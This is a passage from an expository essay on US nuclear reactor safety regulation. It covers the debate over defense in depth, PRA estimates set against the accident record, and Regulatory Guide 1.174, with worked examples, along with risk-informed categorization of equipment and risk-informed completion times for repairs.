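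On the rationalist view, defense in depth compensates for uncertainty and gaps in knowledge, so a plant needs more of it when the risk estimate is less certain. The regulator first sets numerical criteria, such as limits on the frequency of core damage and of large early releases. The analyst then uses a PRA to show that the plant meets them. Next, the analyst examines the uncertainties, especially whatever the model leaves out, and decides what extra protection is needed to compensate for them. Engineers use their judgment only after they have taken the analysis as far as it will go.

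The two views differ most over the containment. The ACRS acknowledged that a plant might conceivably meet the LERF objective without one on a rationalist view. *Empires built on sand* (Downer and Ramana, 2020) reports Westinghouse's calculations for the AP1000, a reactor that the NRC first certified in 2005. Westinghouse calculated a core melt frequency of 4.2 in 10 million per reactor-year and a large release frequency of 3.7 in 100 million. Even if the plant had no containment and every core melt became a large early release, the frequency of these releases would be about one twenty-fourth of the guideline for existing plants, which is 1 in 100,000.

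Now suppose the analysts had underestimated the core melt frequency by a factor of 100. The plant would exceed the guideline about fourfold without a containment, but would stay below it with one, provided the containment held as often as calculated. The best reason to be a structuralist is that an independent barrier limits the damage from an error in the PRA, even if nobody knows where the error is.

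A rationalist can answer that the same reasoning would justify a second containment, and then a third. Somebody has to decide when the protection is sufficient, and money spent on an unnecessary barrier can't be spent on reducing larger risks. A rationalist also doesn't have to accept Westinghouse's figure at face value, and doubts about it could justify a containment.

The NRC's *Certified Minutes of the ACRS/ACNW Joint Subcommittee Meeting* (2000) record that Powers saw a possible paradox in this, because the rationalist uses an analysis to decide where a plant needs protection against errors in that same analysis. Apostolakis replied in effect that nobody can examine a "principle", whereas an engineer who has to name the unquantified uncertainty must examine the quality of the analysis closely. His reply works for weaknesses that the analyst can name, but it does little about those that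 nobody suspects.

### The compromise and Kress's limits

Sorensen and his colleagues proposed a structuralist approach at the top of the safety hierarchy and a rationalist one below it. The regulator would set separate goals for core damage and for either the containment or the radioactive release, so that a plant could not rely on prevention alone. It might also set goals for the frequency of initiating events and the reliability of safety systems. Below that level, defense in depth would be used only to cover uncertainties in the PRA or accidents it leaves out.

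The ACRS used fire to show how the lower level would work. Analysts estimate the frequency of dangerous fires by multiplying the recorded rate of fires by the fraction large enough to do damage and the fraction that start where cables of redundant systems run close together. Both fractions are largely subjective, so the committee considered this a suitable place for prescriptive rules, such as strict administrative controls and periodic inspections. Fire PRAs of the time left out smoke, so the regulator might simply require barriers against it.

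The four authors called the compromise pragmatic. They expected the rationalist model to provide the stronger foundation eventually, once PRA could treat most of the relevant phenomena. The NRC's Regulatory Guide 1.174, issued in 1998, already required risk-informed changes to operating plants to be consistent with defense in depth.

Kress tried to give defense in depth a stopping point. In 1997, according to the NRC's *Defense-in-Depth Observations and Detailed History*, he suggested limits on core damage frequency and on the probability that the containment fails once the core is damaged. He also wanted to mandate certain features outright, including a containment and redundant, diverse shutdown systems. By January 2000 he had turned this into a more general method:

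1. The regulator states how much risk is acceptable and with what confidence the plant must meet that limit.
2. The PRA supplies the uncertainty that analysts can quantify, and experts estimate the rest.
3. The regulator decides how much of the risk reduction must come from prevention and how much from mitigation.

A plant that met both the limit and the division would have enough defense in depth. Kress called the third step a value judgment, and proposals for containments differ widely. The ACRS observed that a containment that failed in about half of core damage accidents would generally satisfy the goal for prompt deaths if the core damage frequency were 1 in 10,000. Separate views that Commissioners added to the 1986 safety goal policy included a limit of 1 failure in 100 such accidents. Both containments would satisfy the goal, so regulators cannot use a PRA to choose between them.

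The second step is no easier. The ACRS wanted a limit on the uncertainty in LERF as well as on LERF itself, and suggested setting it low enough to allow for what the PRA cannot quantify. It gave no method for working out the limit and conceded that choosing it would take considerable judgment.

At the January 2000 meeting, John Garrick of the Advisory Committee on Nuclear Waste challenged the idea of numerical shares, and Thomas Murley, a former head of the NRC's reactor regulation office, was uneasy about it. The staff described a plan closer to the 1999 compromise. Every plant would need certain fundamental elements, while the amount of redundancy, diversity and margin would vary with the uncertainty. The staff would use the numerical goals to derive deterministic requirements but keep the goals themselves out of the regulations. Kress and Apostolakis liked this approach, but a later attempt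 to write a general definition of defense in depth into policy failed.

### How well the arguments for fixed requirements hold up

The most familiar argument is that a PRA omits accidents its analysts did not think of. In edits printed in the NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (1999), Commissioner Edward McGaffigan called this incompleteness PRA's principal weakness and counted the cautious question "what if we are wrong" among the main strengths of the traditional system. But deterministic designers missed accidents too. Until PRA analysts identified it, they had overlooked an accident in which high-pressure reactor water breaks into low-pressure piping that leads outside the containment, so that radioactive material bypasses the building meant to hold it. A containment therefore protects against many unforeseen accidents, as it did at Three Mile Island, but not all of them.

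Common-cause failure justifies some fixed requirements better than others. The two breakers at Salem satisfied the single-failure criterion, but both stuck at the same time. Analysts at least model such failures in a PRA, though with uncertain data. Requirements for backup equipment of a different design, as in the ATWS rule, are easier to defend because they help even when the data are poor.

Organizational failure is harder for both methods to address. Nourbakhsh notes in *Dealing with Beyond-Design-Basis Accidents in Nuclear Safety Decisions* that analysts cannot yet explicitly model the influence of organizational performance. A plant whose managers neglect maintenance may therefore have a very low calculated risk, and the same managers may also neglect the equipment that the rules require. Murley told the January 2000 meeting that Chernobyl had made him realize how a poor safety culture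 could defeat several barriers at once. This is a reason to prefer barriers that depend little on daily conduct, such as a thick concrete building, over those that depend on testing and procedures.

Fixed requirements are easier to inspect only if they are specific. McGaffigan held that inspectors should not have to judge whether a prescribed process matters, and that if it doesn't, the NRC should consider changing the rule. At the 2000 meeting, Robert Budnitz, a former NRC research director, criticized a draft rule for the nuclear waste repository at Yucca Mountain that would have required multiple barriers without stating how much each had to contribute. "Without specificity, you don't know how to regulate," he said. A rule that requires "sufficient defense in depth" is as open to dispute as any PRA, whereas one that requires a second scram system is specific enough to inspect.

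A specific rule also reduces what an operator can gain from a favorable risk estimate. The blogger Devanney, a critic of PRA, points out that experts' estimates of a rare event can differ by a factor of 1,000, so whoever picks the experts can reach almost any target. He adds that the plant's estimate of the risk from a fault often differs from the NRC's. These differences leave room for manipulation, although honest analysts disagree too. Some of the operators' studies behind the blackout rule's results assumed grid failure rates far below the recorded ones, which is a more concrete warning. Peer review and open data can expose such assumptions, but a rule that requires a spare generator applies whether or not anyone finds them.

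### How well the arguments against them hold up

Critics object that fixed requirements draw attention to unlikely accidents, and the emphasis on the largest pipe break did so. Regulators have also been slower to remove unnecessary requirements than to add missing ones. Sorensen and his colleagues noted that the NRC reacted less aggressively when PRA showed a requirement to be superfluous than when it revealed a safety deficiency. Apostolakis said in 2000 that for 20 years the agency had used PRA findings to add requirements, which had made the industry somewhat hostile to the method. Some caution is reasonable, because removing a needed requirement may do more harm than keeping a useless one, but it also lets useless requirements accumulate.

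The lack of a stopping point caused trouble in the licensing of the AP600, the AP1000's smaller predecessor. Westinghouse could not tell what balance between prevention and mitigation the NRC staff wanted, or when it had provided enough mitigation. The staff required a containment spray, and the ACRS endorsed the requirement. Brian McIntyre of Westinghouse suggested in 2000 that the staff's newer approach might have led to a different decision. The rationalist alternative has no automatic stopping point either. The four ACRS authors conceded that under both models, knowledgeable people have to discuss the uncertainties and agree on what is enough.

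Fixed requirements also rest on unstated assumptions about probability. Nourbakhsh reports that people in the past took a "credible" event to mean one more frequent than 1 in a million. PRA makes such assumptions visible, so people can challenge them. This is a good reason to run a PRA alongside the rules, but learning what a rule assumed does little to justify dropping it.

### Observed core melts against predicted frequencies

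The accident frequencies in a PRA should be consistent with the accidents that actually happen. After Fukushima, critics complained that PRAs had given much lower frequencies than a simple count of accidents and had not predicted Fukushima. In *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, Raju (2014) compared the accident record with industry PRAs using Bayesian statistics, which update an initial estimate using evidence. He concluded with very high confidence that the record rules out the industry's results, and that this holds even if safety standards varied over time and between regions.

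Apostolakis (2014), in *Beware of the Assumptions*, gave the practitioners' reply while he was an NRC Commissioner. He set the American record beside the operators' recent PRA estimates:

| Annual frequency per reactor | Estimate from 3,839 US reactor-years (90 percent interval) | Average of recent PRA estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Core damage (one event, Three Mile Island) | 2.6 in 10,000 (1.4 in 100,000 to 7.8 in 10,000) | 4.7 in 100,000 |
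| Large early release (no events) | 2.2 in 100,000 (1.8 in a billion to 1.2 in 10,000) | 4.0 in a million |

One core damage accident in 3,839 reactor-years gives a frequency more than five times the PRA average, but one event is very little evidence. If the PRA average had applied throughout, the chance of at least one such accident would have been about one in six. No large early release occurred, but the statistical estimate of their frequency is also more than five times the PRA average, mainly because the record is short.

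The worldwide record is harder to dismiss. By 2013 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 15,000 reactor-years. At the average rate estimated in American PRAs, 0.7 core damage accidents would be expected in that time. Counting Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as one accident each gives three, and the chance of three or more at that rate would be about 3 percent. Counting the three melted reactors at Fukushima separately gives five, and the chance falls below 1 in 1,000, but those meltdowns were not independent because one tsunami struck all three reactors.

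This comparison applies an American average to a Soviet design and a Japanese site. Apostolakis objected mainly that past and present reactors are not interchangeable, because they differ in design and regulation and because operators and regulators make changes after each accident. By analogy, he noted that four US presidents were assassinated in 211 years, a rate of 1.9 percent a year, but nobody would take that as a modern president's risk. A global average also hides differences between plants. The PRA estimates for 61 American reactors ranged from about 3.5 to 130 in a million, and even sister reactors on one site had different main contributors to risk.

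Apostolakis's objection is sound, but if each accident leads to improvements that make it irrelevant to the next estimate, no accident can ever count against a PRA. He listed a requirement to consider accidents at several reactors at once among the lessons of Fukushima, yet estimates made before that lesson were also supposed to represent the current state of knowledge. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (2016), Apostolakis and the NRC staff members Siu, Stutzke and colleagues answer that PRA informs decisions but is not their sole basis. That is a good defense of risk-informed regulation, and also a reason not to base decisions on the calculated risk alone.

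Near misses supply more data. For each one, an analyst can estimate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, then add up these chances over the years of operation. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues used such events, mainly from second-generation Western reactors, in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*. They found major improvement since Three Mile Island and a recent core damage frequency close to reported PRA values. This is the best empirical support for current PRAs. It is only partly independent of them, because the researchers used elements of PRA to judge how close each event came to disaster.

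### Whether a reactor safety assessment can be validated

Downer and Ramana make a more basic objection, which would apply even if the record looked better. Engineers usually learn how reliable a machine is by watching many copies of it in use. Reactors are too few and too varied for this, and collecting enough data to confirm the claimed failure rates would take thousands of years. Analysts must instead infer the whole plant's reliability from component tests and from models of how the parts, the operators and the site will behave over decades.

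Such an inference can be good enough for many purposes, but Downer and Ramana argue that an extreme claim requires nearly perfect models. Suppose, for example, there is a 1 percent chance that the AP1000's analysts overlooked something that makes its true core melt frequency 1 in 10,000. That possibility adds 1 in a million to the estimate, more than twice the calculated 4.2 in 10 million. About 70 percent of the total risk then comes from the possible error, which the calculated figure leaves out. Downer and Ramana add that engineers design the plant with the same knowledge they use to assess it, so any reason to doubt the assessment is also a reason to doubt the reactor.

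They overstate how far American approval depends on PRA, since an operator must comply with the fixed rules whatever its PRA shows. Their argument also applies to those rules. Nobody can observe enough reactors to prove that a plant with two emergency diesel generators and a containment is safe enough, and the people who designed these safeguards relied on incomplete knowledge. But a containment can still hold even if its designers were wrong about how often it would be needed, whereas omitting it because core melts are estimated to be very rare is justified only if that estimate is right.

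The objection is weaker against comparisons. An analyst can conclude that small leaks contribute more to the risk than large pipe breaks without knowing either frequency to within a factor of ten, if the gap between them is wide. The objection is also weaker against a benchmark of 1 core melt in 10,000 reactor-years than against the AP1000's claimed frequency of about 4 in 10 million. A few tens of thousands of reactor-years of experience can at least cast doubt on whether reactors meet the benchmark, but a fleet of 100 reactors with the AP1000's claimed frequency would average one core melt in about 24,000 years.

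## Regulatory Guide 1.174: the test for risk-informed changes to an operating plant

When an operator asks to drop or relax a requirement, the NRC needs to know how much the change would raise the risk. PRA is best suited to this kind of question, which compares two versions of the same plant. In July 1998 the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 1.174, which sets out an acceptable way to justify such requests. The current version is Revision 3, *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018).

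The guide covers license amendments, exemptions and other changes to a plant's licensing basis (the requirements and commitments the plant must meet) that need NRC approval. It is not a regulation, so an operator may use another method if it can justify it, or rely on traditional engineering analysis and submit no risk information. But the staff will ask for risk information if they learn of an unforeseen hazard, or find that a known one is much more likely than they thought.

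The NRC decided to allow only small increases in risk, because PRA results are uncertain and because new safety problems kept appearing even in a mature industry. It concluded that reactors should routinely operate only at "a prudent margin above adequate protection". The agency could have applied the backfit rule in reverse, which would have let operators drop any measure that adequate protection did not require if it reduced risk only slightly or cost more than its safety benefit was worth.

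### The five principles

A proposed change should meet five principles:

1. It complies with current regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption.
2. It is consistent with defense in depth.
3. It keeps sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the intent of the safety goal policy.
5. The operator monitors the effects of the change.

Only the fourth principle depends on a calculated increase in risk. Under the first, an operator that wants to depart from a rule must openly request an exemption. The NRC's original 1998 version of the guide also listed the option of petitioning to change the rule. To satisfy the third, the operator shows that the plant still complies with the approved codes and standards and meets the limits in its safety analysis. Any revised limits must leave enough margin for uncertainty in the analysis and data.

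Under the fifth principle, the operator has to monitor the affected equipment in case the prediction was wrong. The monitoring must be close enough to reveal deterioration before it endangers safety, and the operator must then find the cause and correct it. The staff worry most about changes that affect a large class of components. If an operator tests hundreds of valves less often, an unexpected form of wear could disable many of them. The NRC therefore expects the operator to introduce the change in stages when the uncertainty is high. The operator keeps the monitoring results on site for inspectors but does not have to report them.

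### The numerical guidelines

The NRC judges the fourth principle mainly by the calculated increases in CDF and LERF. It divides the possible increases into three regions.

| Region | Increase in CDF per reactor-year | Increase in LERF per reactor-year | Treatment by the NRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| III | Below 1 in a million | Below 1 in 10 million | Considers the request without needing the plant's total CDF or LERF |
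| II | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | Considers the request only if the total CDF is below 1 in 10,000 or, for an increase in LERF, the total LERF is below 1 in 100,000 |
| I | Above 1 in 100,000 | Above 1 in a million | Does not normally consider the request |

A request has to pass on both measures. A change that clearly lowers both satisfies the fourth principle without further calculation.

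The NRC's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), the notice that announced the guide, explains where these numbers came from. The limit of 1 in 10,000 on total CDF is the benchmark the Commission endorsed in 1990. The limit on increases in CDF came from the NRC's guidelines for imposing new requirements, so the increase an operator may make is about the size of a safety problem that the NRC would usually not require it to fix. Under those guidelines, a problem that adds less than 1 in 100,000 to the CDF is usually too small to justify a backfit analysis, provided the plant can contain an accident reasonably well.

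The limit on total LERF comes from the objective for prompt deaths. The five plants in NUREG-1150 all had calculated risks well below the safety goals, so the staff calculated the LERF at which their risk would reach the prompt-death objective, after allowing for accidents during shutdown and, in some cases, for external events such as earthquakes. For the plants closest to the objective, that LERF was about 1 in 100,000.

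The increase in risk that an operator may request depends mostly on whether the plant's total CDF is above or below 1 in 10,000. Operators of plants with CDFs of 2 in 100,000 and 8 in 100,000 may both request an increase of up to 1 in 100,000, although reviewers look more closely as a plant approaches a boundary. Above 1 in 10,000, an operator may request only changes that fall in Region III. If the total appears to be considerably higher than that, the NRC expects the operator to concentrate on lowering it.

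Region III was partly a concession to the industry. Commenters on the 1997 draft had argued that plants above the benchmark should still be allowed small increases in risk, and that operators had to supply too much information for minor changes. As a result, even a plant with relatively high risk can sometimes make a change that increases it.

### Two requests to the same plant

In this invented example, a plant has a CDF of 4 in 100,000 per reactor-year and a LERF of 2 in a million. If the cooling circuit leaks, the plant's pumps draw water from a storage tank. When the tank runs low, automatic controls switch the pumps to the water collected at the bottom of the containment. The controls are expensive to maintain, so the operator wants to retire them and have the crew work the valves by hand.

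The operator's PRA estimates that a leak large enough to need the switch happens once in 1,000 reactor-years. The automatic controls fail once in 1,000 demands, and the crew would fail four times in 1,000. If the switch fails, the core is damaged.

Increase in CDF = 0.001 × (0.004 − 0.001) = 3 in a million per reactor-year

This puts the request in Region II. The plant's total would rise from 4 to 4.3 in 100,000, well below 1 in 10,000. Suppose that one in 20 of the additional accidents leads to a large early release. The LERF then rises by 1.5 in 10 million, which is also in Region II. The total LERF of about 2.2 in a million is below the limit of 1 in 100,000. The request meets the numerical guidelines.

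In a second request, the operator asks to retire one of the plant's three emergency feedwater pumps. The ordinary feedwater supply fails once in ten years. Without the third pump, the probability that emergency feedwater also fails would rise from 0.0001 to 0.0021. If both fail, the crew has one fallback for cooling the core, which fails one time in ten.

Increase in CDF = 0.1 × (0.0021 − 0.0001) × 0.1 = 2 in 100,000 per reactor-year

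The plant's total would be 6 in 100,000, well below the benchmark, but the increase is in Region I, so the NRC would not normally consider it. An operator can't use up the gap between its plant's risk and the benchmark in one step.

The operator could combine the second request with an improvement that reduces risk. If better motors on the two remaining pumps reduced the probability of losing emergency feedwater from 0.0021 to 0.0006, the net increase would be 5 in a million, which is in Region II. The NRC allows such combinations, with restrictions. An operator should not offset more risk from a fairly common event with less risk from a rare one, so strengthening the water tank against earthquakes could not compensate for the missing pump. A package also should not turn a minor contributor to risk into a significant one. In this example, loss of feedwater would grow from 2.5 percent of the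 plant's CDF to about 13 percent. The NRC gives 5 percent as an example of a significant share, so the package could still fail.

### How the first request could fail on defense in depth

The original guide said little about how to judge defense in depth, and engineers inside and outside the agency interpreted it differently. In 2011 and 2016 the Commission told the staff to make the guidance more precise, and Revision 3 is mainly a response to those instructions. It describes four layers of defense: a robust design that avoids disturbances, prevention of core damage, the containment, and protection of the public through siting and emergency planning. The operator addresses seven considerations. Reviewers compare the plant before and after the change, using its existing licensing basis as the reference.

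| Consideration | What the operator has to show |
|---|---|
| Balance among the layers | No layer becomes significantly less effective |
| Reliance on programs | Procedures, inspections and training do not replace equipment to an excessive degree |
| Redundancy, independence and diversity | Any loss is acceptable given how often the plant needs the system, what happens if it fails, and the uncertainty |
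| Common-cause failure | The change adds no undefended shared cause of failure and weakens no existing defense |
| Barriers against release | No barrier becomes much more likely to fail, and no new event threatens several at once |
| Human error | The change creates no important action that staff cannot be shown to perform reliably, and does not make existing errors much more likely |
| Design criteria | The plant still meets the intent of the criteria in its licensing basis |

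The request to retire the automatic controls is hard to reconcile with the second of these, because the operator proposes to replace equipment that performs a safety function with a program. The NRC prefers equipment to procedures for safety functions, and it warns that reliance on a program may be excessive when the program replaces "an engineered means of performing a safety function".

The change also creates a new human action. If the crew has only ten minutes to work the valves while dealing with a leak, the operator must show that the crew can do it reliably, perhaps through simulator exercises. Common-cause failure is also a concern. If the two sets of pumps had separate automatic controls, one fault was unlikely to disable both, but now one mistake by the crew could leave both sets unswitched. The PRA may already include that mistake in its figure of four failures in 1,000, but reviewers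 must still consider common causes qualitatively because a model covers only some of them.

A reviewer could therefore reject a request that meets both numerical guidelines. The operator might do better to keep the controls and ask to test them less often.

Reviewers combine the seven considerations into one judgment. Under the guide's unfortunate wording, a change passes if it has no significant impact on a single consideration "or" no significant impact across all seven together. The "or" makes sense only if a change has to pass both tests, although read literally, either would be enough. When the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, asked about a draft whether several small impacts could add up to a significant one, the NRC answered in its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide DG-1285* that they could, and that such a change might then be inconsistent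 with defense in depth.

### Uncertainty in the calculation

The NRC distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty in a PRA. The first concerns parameters, such as how often a pump fails. Analysts assign probabilities to a range of possible values for each parameter, run these through the model, and compare the average result with the guidelines.

A common mistake at this stage is to average uncertain failure rates before multiplying them, which underestimates the risk. Suppose that two identical pumps each fail either once or 19 times in 1,000 demands, and the analysts consider the two rates equally likely. The average rate is 0.01, and squaring it gives a probability of 0.0001 that both pumps fail. But identical pumps presumably have the same rate, so the analysts should square each possible rate first and then average the results. This gives 0.00018, nearly twice as much. This effect is separate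 from common-cause failure, and analysts may ignore it only if they can show that it does not affect the decision.

Uncertainty about the model itself is harder to average. Experts disagree about how to represent human performance, for example, so the operator has to test whether other reasonable assumptions would change the conclusion. In the first request, the crew's failure rate is uncertain. If the crew failed more than 11 times in 1,000 instead of four, the increase in CDF would exceed 1 in 100,000 and the request would move into Region I. Estimates of human error are rarely precise enough to rule that out, as the operators' widely differing figures for manual boron injection showed.

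The NRC asks operators to test only "reasonable" alternatives to an assumption in the PRA, meaning those that the technical community broadly accepts and that have at least as sound a basis as the assumption itself. This limits the calculations that reviewers can demand. It also means that an operator need not test a more pessimistic assumption with somewhat weaker support, even if the consequences would be serious if that assumption were right.

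The third kind of uncertainty comes from what the PRA leaves out. Further analysis can fill some gaps, such as accidents during shutdown. Others, such as the effect of poor management, cannot yet be modeled. During the 1997 consultation, some commenters said that using a PRA inherently accounts for uncertainty, and the NRC replied that it accounts only for the uncertainties in the model. The operator can argue that the missing parts do not matter, accept a stricter limit, or design the change so that it does not affect them. The last option is the most convincing because it does not require knowing how large the omitted risk is.

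### What makes a PRA good enough

In 1998 the NRC had no standard for the quality of a PRA. It had cited a draft report on PRA methods as a possible reference, but commenters objected that the report was too demanding for simple requests, and the agency removed the citation. Until a standard was ready, the staff judged each PRA by the general guidelines in their review plan.

Regulatory Guide 1.200 later filled this gap. Through it, the NRC endorses a standard written by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers and the American Nuclear Society, and describes how independent experts should review a PRA against it. Reviewers look at four things:

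- whether the PRA covers the relevant hazards and operating conditions
- whether it is detailed enough to represent the proposed change
- whether the analysts carried out each technical step properly
- whether it matches the plant as built and operated.

The standard grades the technical work by category, and Category II, which represents current good practice, is usually enough. The operator must send the NRC any findings of the expert review that it has not resolved through an accepted process. The staff then make their own judgment, because a sound PRA may still lack the detail that a particular request needs.

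The more a decision relies on the PRA, the better the PRA must be. A limited PRA may be enough if the change lowers the risk or if the argument rests mainly on traditional engineering analysis. If a type of hazard could affect the decision and the NRC has endorsed a PRA standard for it, the operator should analyze that hazard with a PRA that meets the standard. In 2018 the endorsed standard covered accidents that occur while the reactor is at power. The standards for low power and shutdown were still in preparation, although the numerical guidelines apply to those conditions too.

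The standard makes PRAs easier to compare and exposes poor work. It can't show that the resulting frequencies are right, because an accepted method can contain an error that every PRA using it shares.

### Many small increases

An operator may make many requests over the life of a plant, each with a small effect. Nineteen requests like the first would raise the example plant's CDF from 4 to 9.7 in 100,000, though each would stay within the guidelines for CDF.

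The NRC limits this drift in several ways. Ideally, the operator's PRA should reflect all earlier changes, so that each new request starts from the current total. With each request, the operator lists approved or pending changes that are not yet in the model, the calculated effect of each, and any promises it made to justify them. If the result approaches a guideline, the operator also reports the cumulative effect of past changes and the trend in the plant's risk.

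But the NRC sets no separate limit on the cumulative increase in a plant's risk. The only numerical limit is on total CDF or LERF, and an increase in Region III can go ahead without calculating either. These totals are also estimates, so if an operator revises its PRA and the CDF falls because of new data or a less pessimistic model, the plant gains room to request further increases even though nothing has been done to make it safer.

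The NRC hopes that operators will offset some of this by using PRA to find where requirements should be stricter. It says that operators should propose a suitable requirement when the analysis reveals important equipment that the rules don't address. The staff cannot enforce this through a voluntary guide, and they would normally have to satisfy the backfit rule to impose the requirement themselves. Operators also have a stronger financial reason to look for requirements they can drop than for ones they should add.

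### Separate conditions or a single balance

The guide is not entirely clear on whether a change must satisfy each principle separately or whether strength on one can make up for weakness on another. It tells operators to evaluate a change "in an integrated fashion that ensures that all principles are met". The words "all principles are met" describe five separate conditions, but other passages are closer to weighing the principles against each other. The staff consider the engineering and risk results together, no single analysis is sufficient, and the lines between the regions are deliberately blurry. An operator can argue that a change in Region I should be treated as if it were in Region II, for instance because the PRA omits some of the change's benefits. This discretion disappears in programs built on the guide that let operators approve changes themselves, where an operator whose result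 exceeds a guideline must go to the NRC.

Companies that run reactors have complained that the second principle gives reviewers too much discretion. The Nuclear Energy Institute asked the NRC to delete the seventh consideration, which it called "particularly subjective" because the guide never defines the "intent" of the design criteria. The plant operator Southern Nuclear said technical reviewers were blocking longer repair times for equipment because they disagreed about how much backup remained. It wanted the guide to state that an operator need not preserve the single-failure criterion during a brief repair if the plant met the risk criteria. The NRC refused both requests.

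Southern Nuclear also proposed that an operator could weaken a defense against common-cause failure if it lowered the plant's total risk in some other way. The NRC refused again, saying that lowering total risk is not a defense against common-cause failure. This is the clearest evidence that the agency treats defense in depth as a separate condition, because the trade would have been reasonable if the principles were simply weighed together.

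Others fear that the same flexibility allows a low risk estimate to outweigh the other principles. After the NRC allowed the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to postpone an inspection in 2001, critics complained that the staff had not made sure that all five principles were met. The guide gives this worry some basis. Its terms "small", "sufficient" and "consistent with" leave room for judgment, and calculated risk also affects the judgment about defense in depth. To justify a loss of redundancy, for example, the operator shows that it does not significantly increase the risk. An error in the PRA can therefore undermine both the second and fourth principles, although the second is supposed to protect against errors in the fourth. The NRC limits this overlap by not accepting PRA results as the only evidence that the layers of defense remain in balance, and by requiring a qualitative review of common-cause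 failure.

The most defensible reading is that a change must satisfy all five principles, and that reviewers use all the available evidence to decide whether it satisfies each one. This gives the industry less certainty than it wants, but a precise formula for trading one principle against another would make the whole decision depend on the PRA. This reading protects the plant only if reviewers reach a separate conclusion on each principle and record their reasons. In the first request, a reviewer would then have to explain why a hand-operated switch is an acceptable replacement for an automatic one, and could not justify it solely by the increase being only 3 in a million.

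## Relief from prescriptive requirements at operating plants

Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the NRC judges proposed changes one at a time, but it has also used PRA to relax whole classes of requirements. Operators may choose lighter rules for less important equipment, longer repair times, and a risk-informed alternative to the fire rules. For hydrogen control, the NRC rewrote the requirement itself, so the relief was open to every operating plant.

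In *Risk-informed, performance-based safety*, Kadambi, Wallace and colleagues present the industry's general case that risk-informed, performance-based approaches have saved money and improved safety. They cite a 2008 paper by the Electric Power Research Institute, which lists measured reductions in risk, better focus on safety, more flexible operation and less complexity as benefits. They also warn that PRAs have become more expensive and that more detail does not always bring more insight. The best evidence of a safety gain comes from fire protection, where the new analyses led operators to install equipment.

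### Lighter treatment for less important equipment

Designers traditionally classed equipment as either safety-related or not. Safety-related equipment, which the plant relies on in design-basis accidents, must meet "special treatment" requirements, such as strict quality assurance and testing. The NRC's *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004) describes these requirements as giving increased assurance that the equipment will work. The requirements also make the equipment expensive to buy and maintain.

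PRAs showed that some safety-related equipment hardly affects the risk, while some ordinary equipment affects it a great deal. The 2004 rule, 10 CFR 50.69, therefore divides each of these two classes by importance to risk, creating four risk-informed safety classes (RISC).

| | Safety-significant | Low safety significance |
|---|---|---|
| **Safety-related** | RISC-1 | RISC-3 |
| **Not safety-related** | RISC-2 | RISC-4 |

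The current eCFR text of *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* defines a function as safety-significant if losing it could seriously reduce defense in depth or safety margin, or seriously increase risk. A low PRA result alone is therefore not enough to put equipment in RISC-3. A panel of people who know the plant decides, and it must include experts in PRA, safety analysis, operation, design and the plant's systems. The PRA need only cover accidents that start inside the plant at full power, so the panel may have to use other methods for earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. The panel must categorize whole systems, which prevents an operator from selecting only the components cheapest to downgrade.

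The NRC approves the process, and the operator then categorizes the equipment. For RISC-3 equipment, the operator no longer has to follow the NRC's quality assurance criteria, its special rules on resistance to heat and radiation, or many of the engineering codes' testing and repair requirements. The operator may also stop leak tests on some containment valves and penetrations, such as those an inch wide or less.

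The NRC staff planned the rule to leave the design requirements and the design-basis accidents unchanged. An operator therefore cannot use 50.69 to remove a required pump, but it may buy commercial-grade parts for a pump in RISC-3. The operator must still have "reasonable confidence" that the pump would work in a design-basis accident or an earthquake, and must test it periodically and correct faults. RISC-2 equipment may need more attention than before, because the operator has to check that the equipment's treatment supports the performance the panel assumed.

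The operator must also show that lighter treatment would increase CDF and LERF only slightly. Suppose a plant has a CDF of 40 in a million, and sequences involving RISC-3 equipment contribute 2 percent of it, or 0.8 in a million. If every RISC-3 component failed three times as often and each sequence involved one such failure, the contribution would rise to 2.4 in a million. This increase of 1.6 in a million would be acceptable under the guidelines for changes to a plant. If each sequence involved two such failures, the contribution would rise ninefold, an increase of 6.4 in a million.

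Nobody knows in advance how much the lighter treatment will affect failure rates, which is the program's weak point. The operator has to compare test results with the rates it assumed and make adjustments if performance deteriorates. But detecting a deterioration can take years. If an operator tests 100 valves once a year and each fails once in 1,000 tests, it should expect one failure in ten years. If the failure rate tripled, it would expect only three failures in the same period.

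Southern Nuclear's Vogtle plant in Georgia was the first to use the rule, with the NRC's approval in 2014. By the end of September 2025, operators had submitted 73 applications, counted by reactor, and the agency had approved 67, according to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. The approvals cover roughly seven in ten of the country's operating reactors. In 2025 the agency reminded operators that its quality assurance criteria still applied under a similar method for repairing and replacing pressure equipment, and it reported that later requests to use the method were better.

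### Risk-informed completion times

A plant's license includes technical specifications, which state what equipment must be working and how long the operator has to restore it after a failure. If the operator misses this deadline, called the completion time, it usually has to shut the reactor down. The completion time for an emergency diesel generator is often three days.

A fixed limit stays the same regardless of what else is out of service. Losing one diesel generator matters more when a storm is approaching than when the other diesels and the grid connections are in good order. Shutting down carries some risk, because the plant still needs electricity and cooling. It also costs a 1,000-megawatt plant nearly $1 million a day in lost sales, assuming a price of $40 per megawatt-hour.

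Under the risk-informed program, the operator may calculate a longer time limit for a repair from the plant's actual condition. Each repair may add at most 1 in 100,000 to the probability of core damage. Suppose taking a diesel generator out of service raises the core damage frequency (CDF) by 2 in 10,000 per year.

Allowed time = (1 in 100,000) ÷ (2 in 10,000 per year) = 0.05 years, or about 18 days

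Large early releases have a separate budget of 1 in a million, and the shorter of the two times applies. If the same outage raised the LERF by 3 in 100,000 per year, the operator would have only 12 days.

The operator must recalculate the limit if the plant's condition changes. Suppose a pump fails on day ten and brings the total increase in CDF to 6 in 10,000 per year, and assume the LERF budget does not limit the repair. The first ten days have used about 5.5 in a million of the core damage budget. The remaining 4.5 in a million would last less than three days, so the operator would have to restore the diesel or the pump by about day 13.

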